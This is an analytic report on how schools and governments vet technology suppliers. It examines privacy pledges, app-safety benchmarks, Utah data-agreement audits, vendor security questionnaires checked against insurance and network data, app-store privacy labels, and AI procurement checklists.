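The Forum retired the Pledge on April 25, 2025. According to the retirement notice, *Student Privacy Pledge* (2025), nearly 500 companies had signed it by then, and more than 40 states had passed their own student privacy laws, many of them stricter. The notice reminded schools that vetting a supplier had always meant more than looking for a pledge. John Verdi of the Forum told Mollenkamp (2025), in *Edtech’s ‘Privacy Pledge’ Is Going Away*, that the Pledge wasn't designed for the problems AI raises and that those needed a new approach. Somebody could write a pledge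 about chatbot behavior, but violations would be harder to prove. A regulator can establish with little dispute that a company left a database unencrypted, whereas showing that it broke a promise to "respond appropriately to distress" would require reviewing many transcripts and arguing over how to judge each one.

### The 2022 benchmark

Internet Safety Labs, a nonprofit that tests software, ran the national study, and LeVasseur and Doern (2023) reported the part on pledges and certificates. The team randomly sampled 13 schools in each state and the District of Columbia, 663 in all, and searched school and district websites for apps that students had to use or might use. It found 1,722 apps and tested 1,357 of them. The results describe the apps as they were in 2022, and many have surely changed since.

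Each tested app got one of three scores: Some Risk, High Risk or Do Not Use. An app scored Do Not Use if it met any one of these conditions:

- it showed advertising of any kind;
- it contained a software component from a registered data broker, a company that trades in personal data;
- it contained a component from Facebook, Amazon, Twitter or Adobe, or sent traffic to one of them;
- it included MaxPreps, a school sports platform that runs on advertising;
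- it handled permissions, such as access to the device's data, in a way that the tester found questionable.

This rule is so strict that an app with no ads could score Do Not Use because it contained a Facebook component for logging in. LeVasseur (2026) reports in *Testimony for Vermont H.650* that 78% of the tested apps got the lowest score.

The study then compared apps that had a certification or promise with apps that had neither. The promises were the Pledge and data privacy agreements from the Student Data Privacy Consortium, which supplies schools with standard contracts. The certifications came from 1EdTech and three Safe Harbor programs. Safe Harbor programs are private schemes that the FTC approves to certify compliance with COPPA, the federal law on collecting data from children under 13.

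The table excludes "school utility" apps, the school- or district-branded apps that carry news and notices. LeVasseur and Doern did not publish the column for testable apps, which is a simple calculation from their figures. An app can belong to several groups, and the last row is a subset of the apps with neither a certification nor a promise.

| Group | Apps | Do Not Use | Untestable | Do Not Use, testable apps only | Retargeting ads |
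|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any certification or promise | 431 | 51.5% | 29.9% | 73.5% | 2.0% |
| Neither | 867 | 56.1% | 24.8% | 74.5% | 12.1% |
| Student Privacy Pledge | 158 | 38.6% | 38.6% | 62.9% | 2.1% |
| Consortium agreement | 364 | 53.9% | 28.2% | 74.8% | 2.3% |
| COPPA Safe Harbor | 61 | 73.8% | 16.4% | 88.2% | 0% |
| 1EdTech | 40 | 40.0% | 47.5% | 76.2% | 0% |
| Supplier's own claim of COPPA compliance | 239 | 55.7% | 28.9% | 78.2% | 7.1% |

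The worst score went to 51.5% of the apps with a certification or promise and 56.1% of those without. This comparison favors the first group, which had more apps that the team could not test because they needed a school login, cost money or didn't work. The percentages include these apps in the total, as if they had been tested and had not received the worst score.

In the first group, 222 of 431 apps scored Do Not Use and about 129 were untestable. Excluding the untestable apps leaves 302, of which 73.5% scored Do Not Use. The corresponding share in the second group is 486 of 652, or 74.5%. A difference of one percentage point in samples of this size could easily be chance. The same correction raises the failure rate of apps with the 1EdTech certificate from 40.0% to 76.2%, because the team could test only 21 of the 40 apps and 16 of those failed.

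The correction also has a weakness, because the untestable apps, whose results are unknown, are not a random sample. An app that requires a school login is probably a real school product, and it may well handle data more carefully than a free app that anyone can download.

Retargeting ads, however, were less common in apps with a certification or promise. These ads follow people around the web based on what they did elsewhere. The testers saw them in about 6 of the 302 apps with a certification or promise and in 79 of the 652 without.

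Suppose a school had accepted only apps with some certification or promise. Among the tested apps, it would have accepted 31% of those that scored Do Not Use and 33% of the others. As with the useless checklist in the invented example, the school would have learned almost nothing from a pass. The same rule works much better for detecting retargeting ads. It would have accepted only 7% of the apps that had them, a low miss rate, but it would also have rejected two-thirds of the apps that didn't.

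None of the 51 tested apps with Safe Harbor certificates had retargeting ads; at the rate for apps with no certification or promise, about six would have had them. Yet 21.6% of the certified apps showed some kind of ad, slightly more than the 18.6% of apps with neither a certification nor a promise, and 88% scored Do Not Use. COPPA restricts behavioral advertising aimed at young children but doesn't ban ordinary ads or Facebook components. The certificates seem to have reflected little beyond what the law covers. LeVasseur and Doern interpreted the results similarly and acknowledged that the certification might be working exactly as the regulation intends.

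Retargeting ads tended to be rarer in apps with stronger privacy assurances, but overall risk did not follow the same order. The ads appeared in 12.1% of apps with no certification or promise, 7.1% of apps whose supplier only claimed to comply with COPPA, just over 2% of apps whose supplier had signed something, and none of the certified apps.

The documents may not be responsible for all of this. Companies volunteer for pledges, as they did for web privacy seals, and those that sign may never have used retargeting. The comparison group also included products that the Pledge was never meant to cover. At least 28% of all the apps in the study were general apps, designed for neither education nor children, and such apps probably carry more advertising anyway.

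LeVasseur and Doern caution that they tested free, public versions of the apps, which are often funded by ads, and had no access to the versions that schools license. They estimate that about 81% of what schools recommended was off the shelf, so this limitation affects a minority of the recommendations, but it matters most for the products a district has paid for. They also say that certificates and promises serve different purposes from their safety score, and that they did not set out to judge whether these work. For example, finding a Facebook component in an app doesn't mean that its certificate for legal compliance has failed if the law allows that component.

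Three-quarters of all products failed the rubric, so a failing score does little to separate bad products from very bad ones. The number of disqualifying conditions each failing app met somewhat favors the apps with a certification or promise. Of those that scored Do Not Use, 57% met only one condition, compared with 44% of the failing apps without a certification or promise. For Pledge apps the figure was 67%, and they also had the lowest failure rate in the table, so the Pledge may have carried some information about privacy in general. The evidence for this is weak, because only 97 apps were tested and some were the iPhone and Android versions of the same product.

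The decision to exclude school utility apps matters more than any of this. The Forum, which ran the Pledge, suggested it. With those apps included, 68.9% of Pledge apps scored Do Not Use, compared with 60.6% of apps that had neither a certification nor a promise. Half of the Pledge apps in the study were school utility apps, and 98% of those failed. Excluding them is defensible because a few suppliers, such as Blackboard and Apptegy, produce near-identical apps for many districts, so one bad template can be counted dozens of times. But districts put their own names on these apps, and the Pledge gave no reassurance to a district choosing one in 2022.

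The pattern carries over to AI, though not the percentages. A certificate covering one well-defined practice, such as whether a supplier trains its model on students' conversations, could be quite informative about that practice without helping buyers judge the chatbot's replies.

### Schools that vet their apps

Of the evidence on buyers, the same study comes closest to showing whether schools that do their own checking end up with better apps. LeVasseur and Doern searched school and district websites for signs that a school screened all its technology for student privacy. They found such signs for 190 of the 663 schools (29%). The most common method, found at 69 schools, was to use the Consortium's agreements. Another 53 mentioned an approval process without publishing it. Only three required every app to have signed the Pledge.

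At schools with vetting and schools without it, 58% of the recommended apps scored Do Not Use, 23% High Risk and 2% Some Risk, and 17% could not be tested. Schools that vetted recommended more apps on average (23.6 against 18.5), and so had more Do Not Use apps each (13.8 against 10.8). LeVasseur and Doern wondered whether having a vetting process gives schools a false sense of security and leads them to adopt more apps.

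Perhaps it does, but the way the researchers counted apps could also explain the result. They counted the apps they could find on websites, and a school that vets its apps is more likely to publish a list of approved ones. A school that doesn't vet its apps may use just as many but list fewer of them.

The study has other limits as a test of buyer checking. The team did not check its reading of the schools' websites with the schools, so some of the 473 "non-vetting" schools may have vetted apps without saying so online, which would make any real difference harder to detect. It also had no record of the apps that schools had rejected, which is where good vetting would show. The methods it counted as vetting were mostly document reviews. A school that relies on agreements and privacy policies is reading roughly the same documents that failed to distinguish between the apps in the table above,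 so identical scores aren't so surprising.

Advertising was again the exception. Retargeting ads appeared at 2.1% of schools with vetting and 7.0% of those without, and ads of any kind at 11.1% and 16.1%. The study describes these percentages as shares of schools in one place and shares of apps in another, so they are less trustworthy than the safety scores. Still, the differences are in the same direction as those for certificates. Vetting that covers targeted advertising may reduce it.

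LeVasseur and Doern recommend that vetting include a yearly audit of where each app sends data, but say schools can't reasonably do this with their resources. Internet Safety Labs had an interest in this conclusion because it was about to launch safety labels based on its own tests, but the point about resources is hard to dispute.

### Utah compares contracts with recordings

In most places, a tester who records an app's traffic has nothing exact to compare it with, because privacy policies are so vague. In Utah, however, state law requires contracts with suppliers that receive student data, and most districts meet the requirement with the Consortium's standard data privacy agreement. A schedule in the agreement lists 79 kinds of data, such as name, email address, grades and bus assignment. The supplier ticks the ones its product collects, and breaks the agreement if the product collects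 anything else.

Once one district has signed an agreement, others can join by adding a single page. Keith and colleagues, a team from Brigham Young University and Internet Safety Labs that worked with the Utah State Board of Education, collected 3,162 of these documents. Of these, 911 were original agreements, and in the other 2,251, districts joined another district's agreement. This saves small districts a lot of work, but it also spreads a mistake in one schedule to every district that joins.

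The team chose 100 apps from the roughly 3,000 in use, favoring common ones and covering different kinds of contract. For each app, a tester set up a profile of a student under 13, spent 15 to 20 minutes using every available feature, and recorded the traffic. That comes to about 30 hours of use for all 100 apps, not counting analysis.

In the report, published in August 2025, 44 of the 85 apps with standard agreements (52%) collected at least one kind of data that their agreement did not allow. The worst app collected 13 such kinds, but 18 of the 44 collected only one. LeVasseur's testimony gives the figure as 44%, apparently because it divides by all 100 apps, including those without a standard agreement. The 85 also count some products more than once, because the results list teacher and student accounts separately and include a repeat test of one app. Merging these barely changes the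 result, leaving 40 of 78 products, or 51%.

Keith and colleagues also report that 36% of apps shared data with advertising companies, and that one app shared data with 54 of them. The companies most often received a unique identifier, a code that lets them recognize the same user across different sites.

#### Why an app may not match its agreement

Much of this probably had innocent causes. Whoever signed for the company may have ticked the wrong boxes without knowing what the app collected, or the company may have updated the app after signing. The form is also easy to fill in wrongly. It has no box for unique identifiers, so suppliers must remember to write them in under "Other", and some may have thought the box for IP addresses and cookies covered them. Older versions of the agreement defined student data as what the district provided, so suppliers left out whatever the app generated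 or the student typed in.

The average agreement had only three boxes ticked on its schedule, and four of the tested products had a signed agreement with none. All four collected data in at least one test, and any collection counts as a violation when the schedule is blank. A district officer could have caught this just by reading the agreement, since it is not very believable that an online learning tool collects nothing about its users. Few other faults in this body of evidence could be found by careful reading alone.

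Some suppliers made the reverse error and ticked far more boxes than they seemed to need. The library app Destiny Discover had permission to collect 29 kinds of data. The testers saw it collect none of them, but they did see it collect one kind that was not on the list. Ticking every box helps a supplier avoid breaching its contract, but it makes the schedule useless to a parent who wants to know what the app collects.

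#### What the suppliers answered

Before publishing, the team let every supplier see its own results and respond. A representative of the State Board's privacy team wrote the letters, tracked down replacements for dead email addresses and argued over details. This took another ten months, longer than the testing.

Fifty suppliers got a letter about a mismatch with their schedule. Thirty-one signed a new agreement or committed to sign one. Thirteen explained the difference satisfactorily, mostly by pointing out that the tester had used a consumer account. A consumer version may ask for a child's birth date and a parent's contact details to comply with COPPA, while the school version does not. The researchers removed the items explained this way from the results. Five suppliers never replied, and one, Loom, said that its new owner did not allow customer-specific agreements.

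So the usual remedy was to change the document to fit the app. Where the app needs the data, that is the right fix, because a district can now see what it's agreeing to. But the app still transmits the same student data. Something similar happened with CoolMathGames.com, where Internet Safety Labs had found advertising based on children's location. After the lab published its findings, the company updated the site and its policies to say that the site was not intended for children under 13.

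Other suppliers did change their products. Of the 28 sent a letter about advertising, seven altered their websites or had already done so, typically by removing a tracking pixel or changing the settings for embedded videos. Six corrected misconfigured analytics. The Board's representative believed these faults were unintentional, which seems plausible, since embedded videos can set advertising cookies by default. A vendor questionnaire won't reveal an unintentional fault, because the person filling it in doesn't know about it.

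The replies about product versions were the hardest to assess. Twenty of 36 suppliers said that their student or school versions contained no targeted advertising, or no advertising at all, but Keith and colleagues could not establish which version Utah's schools were using. One supplier had not offered its student version on its website until the team pressed for an explanation. The results therefore show what could happen to a student's data, and the actual exposure may be much smaller for some apps.

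A supplier that answered adequately could have its name removed from the report, and most did. This was a sensible way to get cooperation, and the Board still knows who they are. But a district in another state checking whether its reading app was among the 44 will mostly find code numbers. The remaining names belong to suppliers with clean results, such as Desmos and Typing Club, or to suppliers that didn't respond properly.

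#### One app, two tests

The team happened to test one app twice, several months apart. The app sent data to nine outside companies in the first test, eight of them in advertising, and to none in the second. The supplier may have switched the sharing off permanently, but Keith and colleagues think it at least as likely that the app shares data when someone opens an account and then on a schedule, and that the second test fell between two rounds. A recording can therefore prove that an app shares data, but not that it never does.

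If that is true of data sharing, which usually follows fixed rules in the software, it is more true of a chatbot's replies. The tester would also lack the list of ticked boxes that made the Utah comparison possible, because no contract lists the replies a chatbot may give to a 12-year-old. Somebody would first have to decide which replies count as violations.

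## Vendor questionnaires checked against incidents and measurements

Buyers often assess how well a supplier protects student data by sending it a security questionnaire, with dozens or hundreds of questions on topics such as encryption, backups and staff training. Buyers can rarely inspect these things themselves, but researchers have compared companies' answers with insurance claims, and app developers' answers with the data their apps send.

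### How a questionnaire works

Two standard questionnaires are common across industries. The Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG) dates from 2005 and comes from Shared Assessments, an organization for people who manage the risks of using outside suppliers. The Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ) covers cloud services and comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Both have hundreds of questions, and completing a questionnaire can take a supplier 5 to 15 hours, according to *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk* (Lee, 2025).

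Universities have their own form for suppliers to fill in, the HECVAT. University staff wrote it with EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education. It covers security, privacy, accessibility and compliance, according to EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit*. The current version has 321 questions in seven sections, according to SaltyCloud's *What Is the HECVAT?*.

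A university that wants to buy a tutoring chatbot sends the form to the supplier, where someone in security or sales answers the questions and perhaps attaches policies or a SOC 2 audit report. A genuine audit report is stronger evidence than a ticked box. Some large suppliers keep a standard set of answers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers customers approved answers to the more than 70 questions in an older, shorter version of the HECVAT. The university's reviewer then decides whether the answers are good enough by working through tabs marked "Evaluation", as EDUCAUSE's *How to Use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* explains.

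Version 4 of the HECVAT questionnaire, released in February 2025, added questions about AI. They cover AI governance, and suppliers answer them only if they apply to the product, according to SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4* (2025). A shared index of completed forms closed in July 2025, so a small college now has to get each form from the supplier.

A completed questionnaire doesn't capture changes the supplier makes afterward. Buyers often send a new one only once a year, but suppliers of online software change their products all the time, as Thiyagarajan and Somasundharam point out in an article for ISACA, an association of IT auditors. A supplier could replace its chatbot's underlying model a week after filling in the form, and all its answers about passwords and backups would still be true.

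1EdTech's *TrustEd Apps Security Practices Rubric* (2023) is a shorter form, based on the old HECVAT Lite, that suppliers of classroom tools use to vet themselves. It is meant for tools with limited access to data, and 1EdTech warns against using it to make decisions about high-risk tools. A tutoring chatbot could easily be mistaken for a low-risk tool because it may need very little student data, even though its replies may make it risky.

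### Whether buyers believe the answers

Many professional buyers don't trust suppliers' answers to questionnaires. *State of Third-Party Risk Management 2020* (RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute, 2020) surveyed 154 people who manage supplier risk, about two-thirds of them in financial services. Only 34% believed suppliers' answers, and 14% were highly confident that suppliers met the security requirements. Yet 81% said that at least three-quarters of their suppliers passed with no exceptions.

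That last figure is not entirely clear, because elsewhere the same survey gives 81% as the share of programs that rarely require suppliers to fix anything. This is a different finding, since a buyer may see a problem but lack the power to get it fixed.

Cyentia Institute's *2024 State of Third-Party Risk Management* (2024), a follow-up with 112 respondents, found that only 4% were highly confident that questionnaire answers matched reality. Because that is four or five people and the question seems to have changed, the drop from 14% to 4% is weak evidence that trust has fallen.

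Secondhand reports can exaggerate such figures. Security Magazine's *The value of better data in third-party risk assessments* (2021) reported that 85% of security professionals don't believe the questionnaire answers. If 34% believed them in 2020, at most 66% didn't. The 85% figure may come from the 86% who were not highly confident in the answers, a much milder doubt.

Most of these surveys come from companies that sell an alternative. RiskRecon sells security ratings based on outside measurements, and it recruited many of its respondents at its own workshops. Lee, who repeats the 34% figure, wrote for Vanta, which sells compliance software. Thiyagarajan and Somasundharam founded a company that sells AI for supplier reviews. The Ponemon-Sullivan Report's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments* (2026) described slow replies from suppliers and incomplete fixes, based on 1,465 responses to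 a survey for ProcessUnity, another seller.

The complaints may still be fair, but disbelief in the answers doesn't measure how often they are false. Distrusting every answer also doesn't help a buyer identify the false ones.

### Answers compared with insurance claims

Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) is a rare public test of whether companies' questionnaire answers are related to the incidents they have. The insurance broker matched organizations' answers to its own security questionnaire with US insurance records from November 2020 to November 2021. An incident was either a claim or a notice to the insurer about something that might lead to one.

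These organizations were describing their own security to a broker rather than a customer, but their motives were probably similar to a vendor's. Marsh's *Cyber Self-Assessment* is also used in applications for cyber insurance, so a company has a reason to look good. It also has a reason to be careful, because an insurer may refuse to pay if an applicant misstated something important.

For each question, Marsh McLennan calculated a "signal strength":

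signal strength = P(incident | "no") / P(incident | "yes").

A value of 1 means the answer gives no information, and a value of 2 means incidents were twice as common among organizations that answered "no". The table shows four of the ten strongest questions. The last two columns, which Marsh McLennan did not publish, show what would happen if a buyer rejected every organization that answered "no", assuming that the overall incident rate of 9.6% applies to the same organizations.

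| Practice | Answered "yes" | Signal strength | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software enforces secure settings and reapplies them | 96% | 5.58 | 81% | 2% |
| Software manages administrator rights on each computer | 35% | 2.92 | 16% | 63% |
| The target for patching high-severity flaws is seven days | 24% | 2.19 | 13% | 75% |
| Staff get simulated phishing emails at least once a year | 89% | 1.76 | 82% | 10% |

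The question about secure settings has by far the strongest link to incidents. On these assumptions, about 45% of organizations that answered "no" had an incident, compared with 8% of those that answered "yes". But so few answered "no" that rejecting them all would have avoided only about a fifth of the organizations with incidents. Using the question about patching instead would have avoided most of the organizations with incidents, but it would also have meant rejecting three-quarters of those without.

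The two rates would add up to 100% for a useless question. For these four, they add up to between about 79% and 92%, so the answers carry some information, but any single answer would be a weak basis for choosing a supplier.

The multi-factor authentication results show how much a question's wording matters. Requiring it for remote logins had a signal strength of 1.25, but requiring it for administrator accounts had a signal strength of 0.85, so organizations that said they did this had slightly more incidents than those that said they didn't. Organizations that answered "yes" to all three questions on the subject did better, with a combined signal strength of 1.44. A buyer who asks only "Do you use multi-factor authentication?" would give the same credit to a company that uses it everywhere and one that uses it in a single place.

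Marsh McLennan describes the signal strengths as the "impact" of each control, which overstates the evidence. It looked at each control separately, and a company that neglects its basic settings probably neglects other things too. Size and industry could also explain part of the pattern. Education, for example, had an incident rate of 18.8%, about twice the average, and lagged on several of the controls. The ten published questions are also the strongest from a much longer list, so some of them probably ranked that high partly by chance. The report doesn't give the number of organizations or any margins of error.

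Another problem is that Marsh McLennan doesn't show that the answers came before the incidents. A company that has just had a break-in may well start requiring multi-factor authentication and then answer "yes", which could help explain the signal strengths below 1.

### Predicting breaches from outside

Another approach ignores what companies say about themselves and uses only information available from outside their networks. In 2015, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues tried to predict security incidents this way in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, using 258 measurements of each organization's network. Five covered misconfigurations, such as untrusted website certificates and mail servers that strangers could use to send spam, and one was the network's size. The rest tracked how many of the network's internet addresses appeared on public blacklists for spam, phishing and scanning, and how this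 changed over time.

The team matched these measurements with more than 1,000 incidents reported in 2013 and 2014. They trained a statistical model on roughly the earlier half of the incidents, then tested it on the later half, together with randomly chosen organizations with no reported incident. The model flagged 90% of the victims and 10% of the others.

That is far better than any row in the table above, but the comparison isn't fair to questionnaires. Liu and colleagues combined 258 measurements, while Marsh McLennan examined one answer at a time, and the two studies covered different kinds of incidents in different years. A proper comparison would test both methods on the same companies.

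Even error rates this low would give a buyer many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 suppliers will have an incident. The model would flag 90 of them, along with 990 of the other 9,900, so only about 8% of the flagged suppliers would have an incident. A pass would be more informative, because only 10 of the 8,920 suppliers that passed would have an incident, or about 0.1%, compared with 1% of all suppliers.

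The true error rates are also uncertain. Organizations keep many incidents quiet, so some of those counted as non-victims had probably had one. When hackers defaced the website of Mansfield, Ohio, the model had to use measurements of the hosting company's whole network. Many of the incidents were attacks on websites, which may be easier to predict from outside than password theft. Two of the researchers were also affiliated with QuadMetrics, a private company.

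The predictions depended more on how long an organization's bad periods lasted and how often they returned than on the amount of spam and other malicious traffic. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign of how quickly the organization cleaned up. Any supplier can write that it has a process for responding to incidents, but it has to fix the problem to get its addresses off blacklists quickly.

Commercial ratings now use similar measurements. Marsh McLennan's *Measuring cyber resilience* reports that ratings from the company Bitsight had a statistically significant association with incidents across 365,000 companies. Even a weak relationship can be significant in a sample that large, so a buyer can't tell from this result how often the ratings are wrong.

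### App-store labels compared with what apps send

Apple and Google make developers fill in a form about the data their apps collect, and the companies publish the answers in their app stores as privacy labels. The form is a short vendor questionnaire with public answers, which researchers can check by testing the apps' network traffic.

*AVP-Inspect* (Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues, 2026) compared the privacy disclosures of 324 apps for the Apple Vision Pro, a headset, with the data the apps sent. The team built a device that the headset accepted as a mouse and keyboard, so that software could explore each app for up to 20 minutes while they recorded the app's traffic. Of the 247 apps that sent any data, 188 (76%) sent something that their developers had not properly disclosed in a label, a privacy policy or a technical file that Apple uses in its reviews. On 50 other apps, the tool found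 151 of the 157 violations that people had found by hand.

The labels alone had 1,785 violations. In 1,127 cases the label left out data that the app sent, and in 658 it contradicted the traffic. Many of the undisclosed items were things such as device identifiers or usage statistics. Some of these matter little to a parent, but identifiers make tracking possible.

An older study, *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022), similarly found faulty labels on 3,423 of 5,102 iPhone apps, or 67%. The researchers chose apps partly because the labels and policies disagreed or the apps could access sensitive data, so the rate for all apps may be lower.

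#### Misunderstanding or concealment

Most of the evidence suggests that the 658 contradictions came from confusion rather than lying. Developers build apps partly from other companies' code, for example to count users or show advertisements, and often don't know what data that code sends. It caused most of the violations on the Vision Pro. Xiao and colleagues checked the instructions that 18 suppliers of such code gave developers for filling in Apple's label, and found that 14 were incomplete, wrong or vague. Code from one supplier, Flurry, collected precise locations in 76 apps, but Flurry's instructions didn't tell developers to declare location.

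Developers also make reporting mistakes that don't benefit them. Khedkar, Mondal and Bodden (2024), in *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?*, compared Google's labels with the code of 20 apps. They concluded that Signal had reported too little data collection and Instagram too much. They counted any data that an app's screens, code or permissions could take in as collected, so some of the disagreement may come from differing definitions. Still, a company trying to hide its data collection would be unlikely to over-report it.

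Labels also go out of date. Alsahdi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Because I didn't touch these and even don't know why I should*, followed 926,240 apps and found that fewer than 6% changed their labels in about four years. They then emailed 7,000 developers, got 128 replies and interviewed 19 people. They attribute inaccurate labels more to uncertainty, poor tools and divided responsibility than to intent to deceive. But developers who deliberately hide something probably don't volunteer for interviews about privacy. Many of those who replied saw the label as a way to market their apps as privacy-friendly, which gives them a reason to settle doubts in their own favor.

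The most suspicious cases are apps labeled as collecting no data. Ali, Balash and colleagues (2023) compared labels with privacy policies for 474,669 apps and found that some with this label had policies that openly contradicted it. This looks like carelessness, since the policies disclosed the collection, but it could also suit a developer who expects people to read only the label.

A developer's response after learning of the fault is better evidence of intent. Xiong and colleagues contacted the developers of 119 apps and heard back from 10. Two agreed to improve their disclosures, while others defended their labels or disputed the findings. Silence doesn't prove concealment, but a developer who has seen the recording and keeps the same label can no longer claim to be unaware of the fault.

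AI suppliers that build products on another company's model are in much the same position as these developers. When a school asks whether a supplier's chatbot recognizes signs of distress, the supplier might sincerely answer "yes" because the company behind the model said it does.

### When AI writes the answers and AI reads them

Some suppliers now use AI tools to search their policies and past answers and draft replies for an employee to approve. Some buyers use AI tools to summarize the completed form and suggest follow-up questions. In August 2026 EDUCAUSE ran a session for universities, *Using AI to Analyze and Evaluate the HECVAT* (2026), and noted that some reviewers find such tools valuable while others doubt their reliability. More than half the organizations in a survey by KPMG (2026) were exploring AI for managing supplier risk, but only a quarter found it "very effective". These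 opinions don't show how often AI-written answers are wrong, or how often buyers' tools detect the errors.

Even if both tools read every document correctly, a false answer could still pass. Suppose a university asks whether a supplier encrypts all student data. The supplier's tool finds a policy stating that it does and drafts a "yes". The university's tool compares the answer with the attached policy and finds that they match. But the policy is false, and the data is stored in plain text, as it was at Illuminate Education.

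An AI reader could still help find contradictions, since few people will closely compare 321 answers with an audit report. *PrivPRISM* (2026) and *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) already use software to do something similar on a large scale, comparing Google's labels with developers' privacy policies. A disagreement between two documents shows the buyer what to ask about next, because at least one is wrong or incomplete, but documents that agree may both be wrong.

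Vendors can use AI to write long answers with little effort, so a detailed reply may no longer indicate that somebody at the company spent time on the question. Buyers should therefore give less credit for polish.

### Which questions are worth asking

The evidence favors a few specific questions over hundreds of general ones. A supplier can answer "yes" to "Do you test how the chatbot responds to self-harm?" after trying three messages. A district would learn more by asking how many simulated conversations about self-harm the supplier ran on the version it is selling, how many the chatbot failed, and whether the district can have the transcripts.

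The district also needs a way to check the answer. It could repeat a few of the conversations and see whether the replies are similar. They won't match word for word, but a large difference would be a good reason to ask more questions. This check also makes the answer harder to fake, because a supplier can quickly invent many reassuring transcripts with AI but can't easily make the real product behave like them.

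A supplier also has a reason to check its answers if the district attaches them to the contract and can cancel if they prove false. The Illuminate case shows that enforcement can take years, so a right to cancel may be more useful to a school than the hope of a regulator's fine. But penalties also encourage suppliers to give answers so broad that nothing could violate them, like those of the Utah suppliers that ticked far more kinds of data than they seemed to need, so the district should treat a vague answer as a missing one.

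Some suppliers will admit they haven't counted their chatbot's failures. This admission is more informative than an unsupported "yes", because a supplier has little reason to make it unless it is true.

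## Government checklists for buying AI

Several checklists exist for governments that buy AI. The table compares four of them, which differ most in who has to answer.

| Instrument | Who answers | What is scored | Must anyone run the system before purchase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI Coalition's FactSheet | The supplier | Nothing | No |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | The department that will use the system | Risk, with a possible deduction for safeguards | No, but a separate rule requires departments to test their systems |
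| World Economic Forum's workbook | The buying agency | Depends on the government that adopts it | Depends on the government that adopts it |
| US federal memoranda M-25-22 and M-26-04 | The supplier provides documents, and the agency judges them | M-26-04 has no scores | Not under M-26-04; M-25-22 reportedly requires independent evaluation |

### How the four work

#### The FactSheet

San José started the GovAI Coalition because suppliers were reluctant to answer its questions about privacy and data, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. Other agencies had the same trouble, and about 50 of them met in November 2023. The Coalition published its FactSheet in March 2024.

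The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* has blank boxes for the supplier to fill in under headings such as "Purpose", "Intended Domain" and "Training Data". Nobody scores the answers, and Kuehnert and colleagues found that the Coalition mostly checks that the form is complete and leaves each agency to evaluate them.

The researchers scored 39 completed forms on a three-point scale, and 22 got the lowest mark for training data. One supplier reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. Another measured performance by the time its product saved on writing reports.

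The Coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed forms, many of them public, so suppliers tend to write them as advertisements. They also leave out details that competitors could use. "Everything's FOIAed", one supplier told the researchers, meaning that anyone can request it under public records laws.

San José itself uses the form as one step among several. Its privacy office approves low-risk purchases quickly. For high-risk purchases, it requires a FactSheet, which privacy and cybersecurity staff review before testing begins (Kim and Kesari, 2026, *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists).

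#### Canada's impact assessment

In Canada, the buyer fills in the checklist. Federal departments that automate administrative decisions, such as who gets a benefit, must complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026. It has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The risk answers can add up to 169 points, of which 55 are for the data the system uses, 52 for its possible effects on people and only 15 for the algorithm.

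A department can deduct 15% from its risk score only if it earns at least 80% of the 77 points available for safeguards, which takes 62 points. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the system's level, from I (25% or less) to IV (more than 75%).

Suppose a system has 48 risk points, or 28% of the maximum, which puts it at Level II. Its score stays the same unless it has at least 62 safeguard points, in which case the score falls to 40.8, or 24%, and the system drops to Level I. Only systems at Level II or above need a peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, so a department can avoid a review by describing its own safeguards well enough.

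A department that doesn't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit, but it means that an unknown risk is scored as the lowest risk. If the same department didn't know the answers behind 8 of its 48 points, its score would fall to 40, again Level I. Departments that buy from secretive suppliers probably have the most unknown answers.

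Departments complete the assessment twice, once when they start designing a project and again before the system goes into service. The rule makes more sense the first time, when much is still undecided, but the instructions don't limit it to that round.

No question in the assessment requires anyone to run the system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which requires the assessment, separately requires departments to test their systems and monitor the outcomes. But its deadline for the final assessment is the start of production, and a department may have paid for the system long before then.

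#### The World Economic Forum's workbook

The World Economic Forum published *AI Procurement in a Box* in 2020 as a template for governments to adapt. *AI Procurement Checklists* (Zick, Kortz and colleagues, 2024) quotes its instruction to "enable end-to-end auditability" with a log of how the developer trained, tested and introduced the system. An agency that follows this instruction should get a record of the supplier's tests. The agency may also have to run its own tests, depending on how its government has adapted the template.

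#### US federal rules

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for other federal agencies, issued two memoranda on buying AI in 2025. M-25-22, from April, covers AI in general. It requires independent evaluation of the systems that agencies acquire, according to *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026).

M-26-04, from December, covers large language models and has a narrower purpose. It aims to ensure that models are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), as the memorandum is titled, agencies must request four things from a supplier:

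- a policy on acceptable use;
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes such things as how the developer trained the model, what risks it found and how the model scored on standard tests;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to complain about outputs, for which a general email inbox is enough.

Agencies can also choose to request bias test results. They then decide whether the model complies, and they don't have to run it first.

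OMB gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their buying policies. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its mandatory policy in May.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for many agencies, added a contract clause that took effect on October 19, 2026. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that suppliers must report within seven days any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or makes its answers less truthful. Reporting depends on the supplier noticing the change and judging it material. The government may test the model and suspend its use at any time, but the clause does not require it to test.

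### The expertise a checklist assumes

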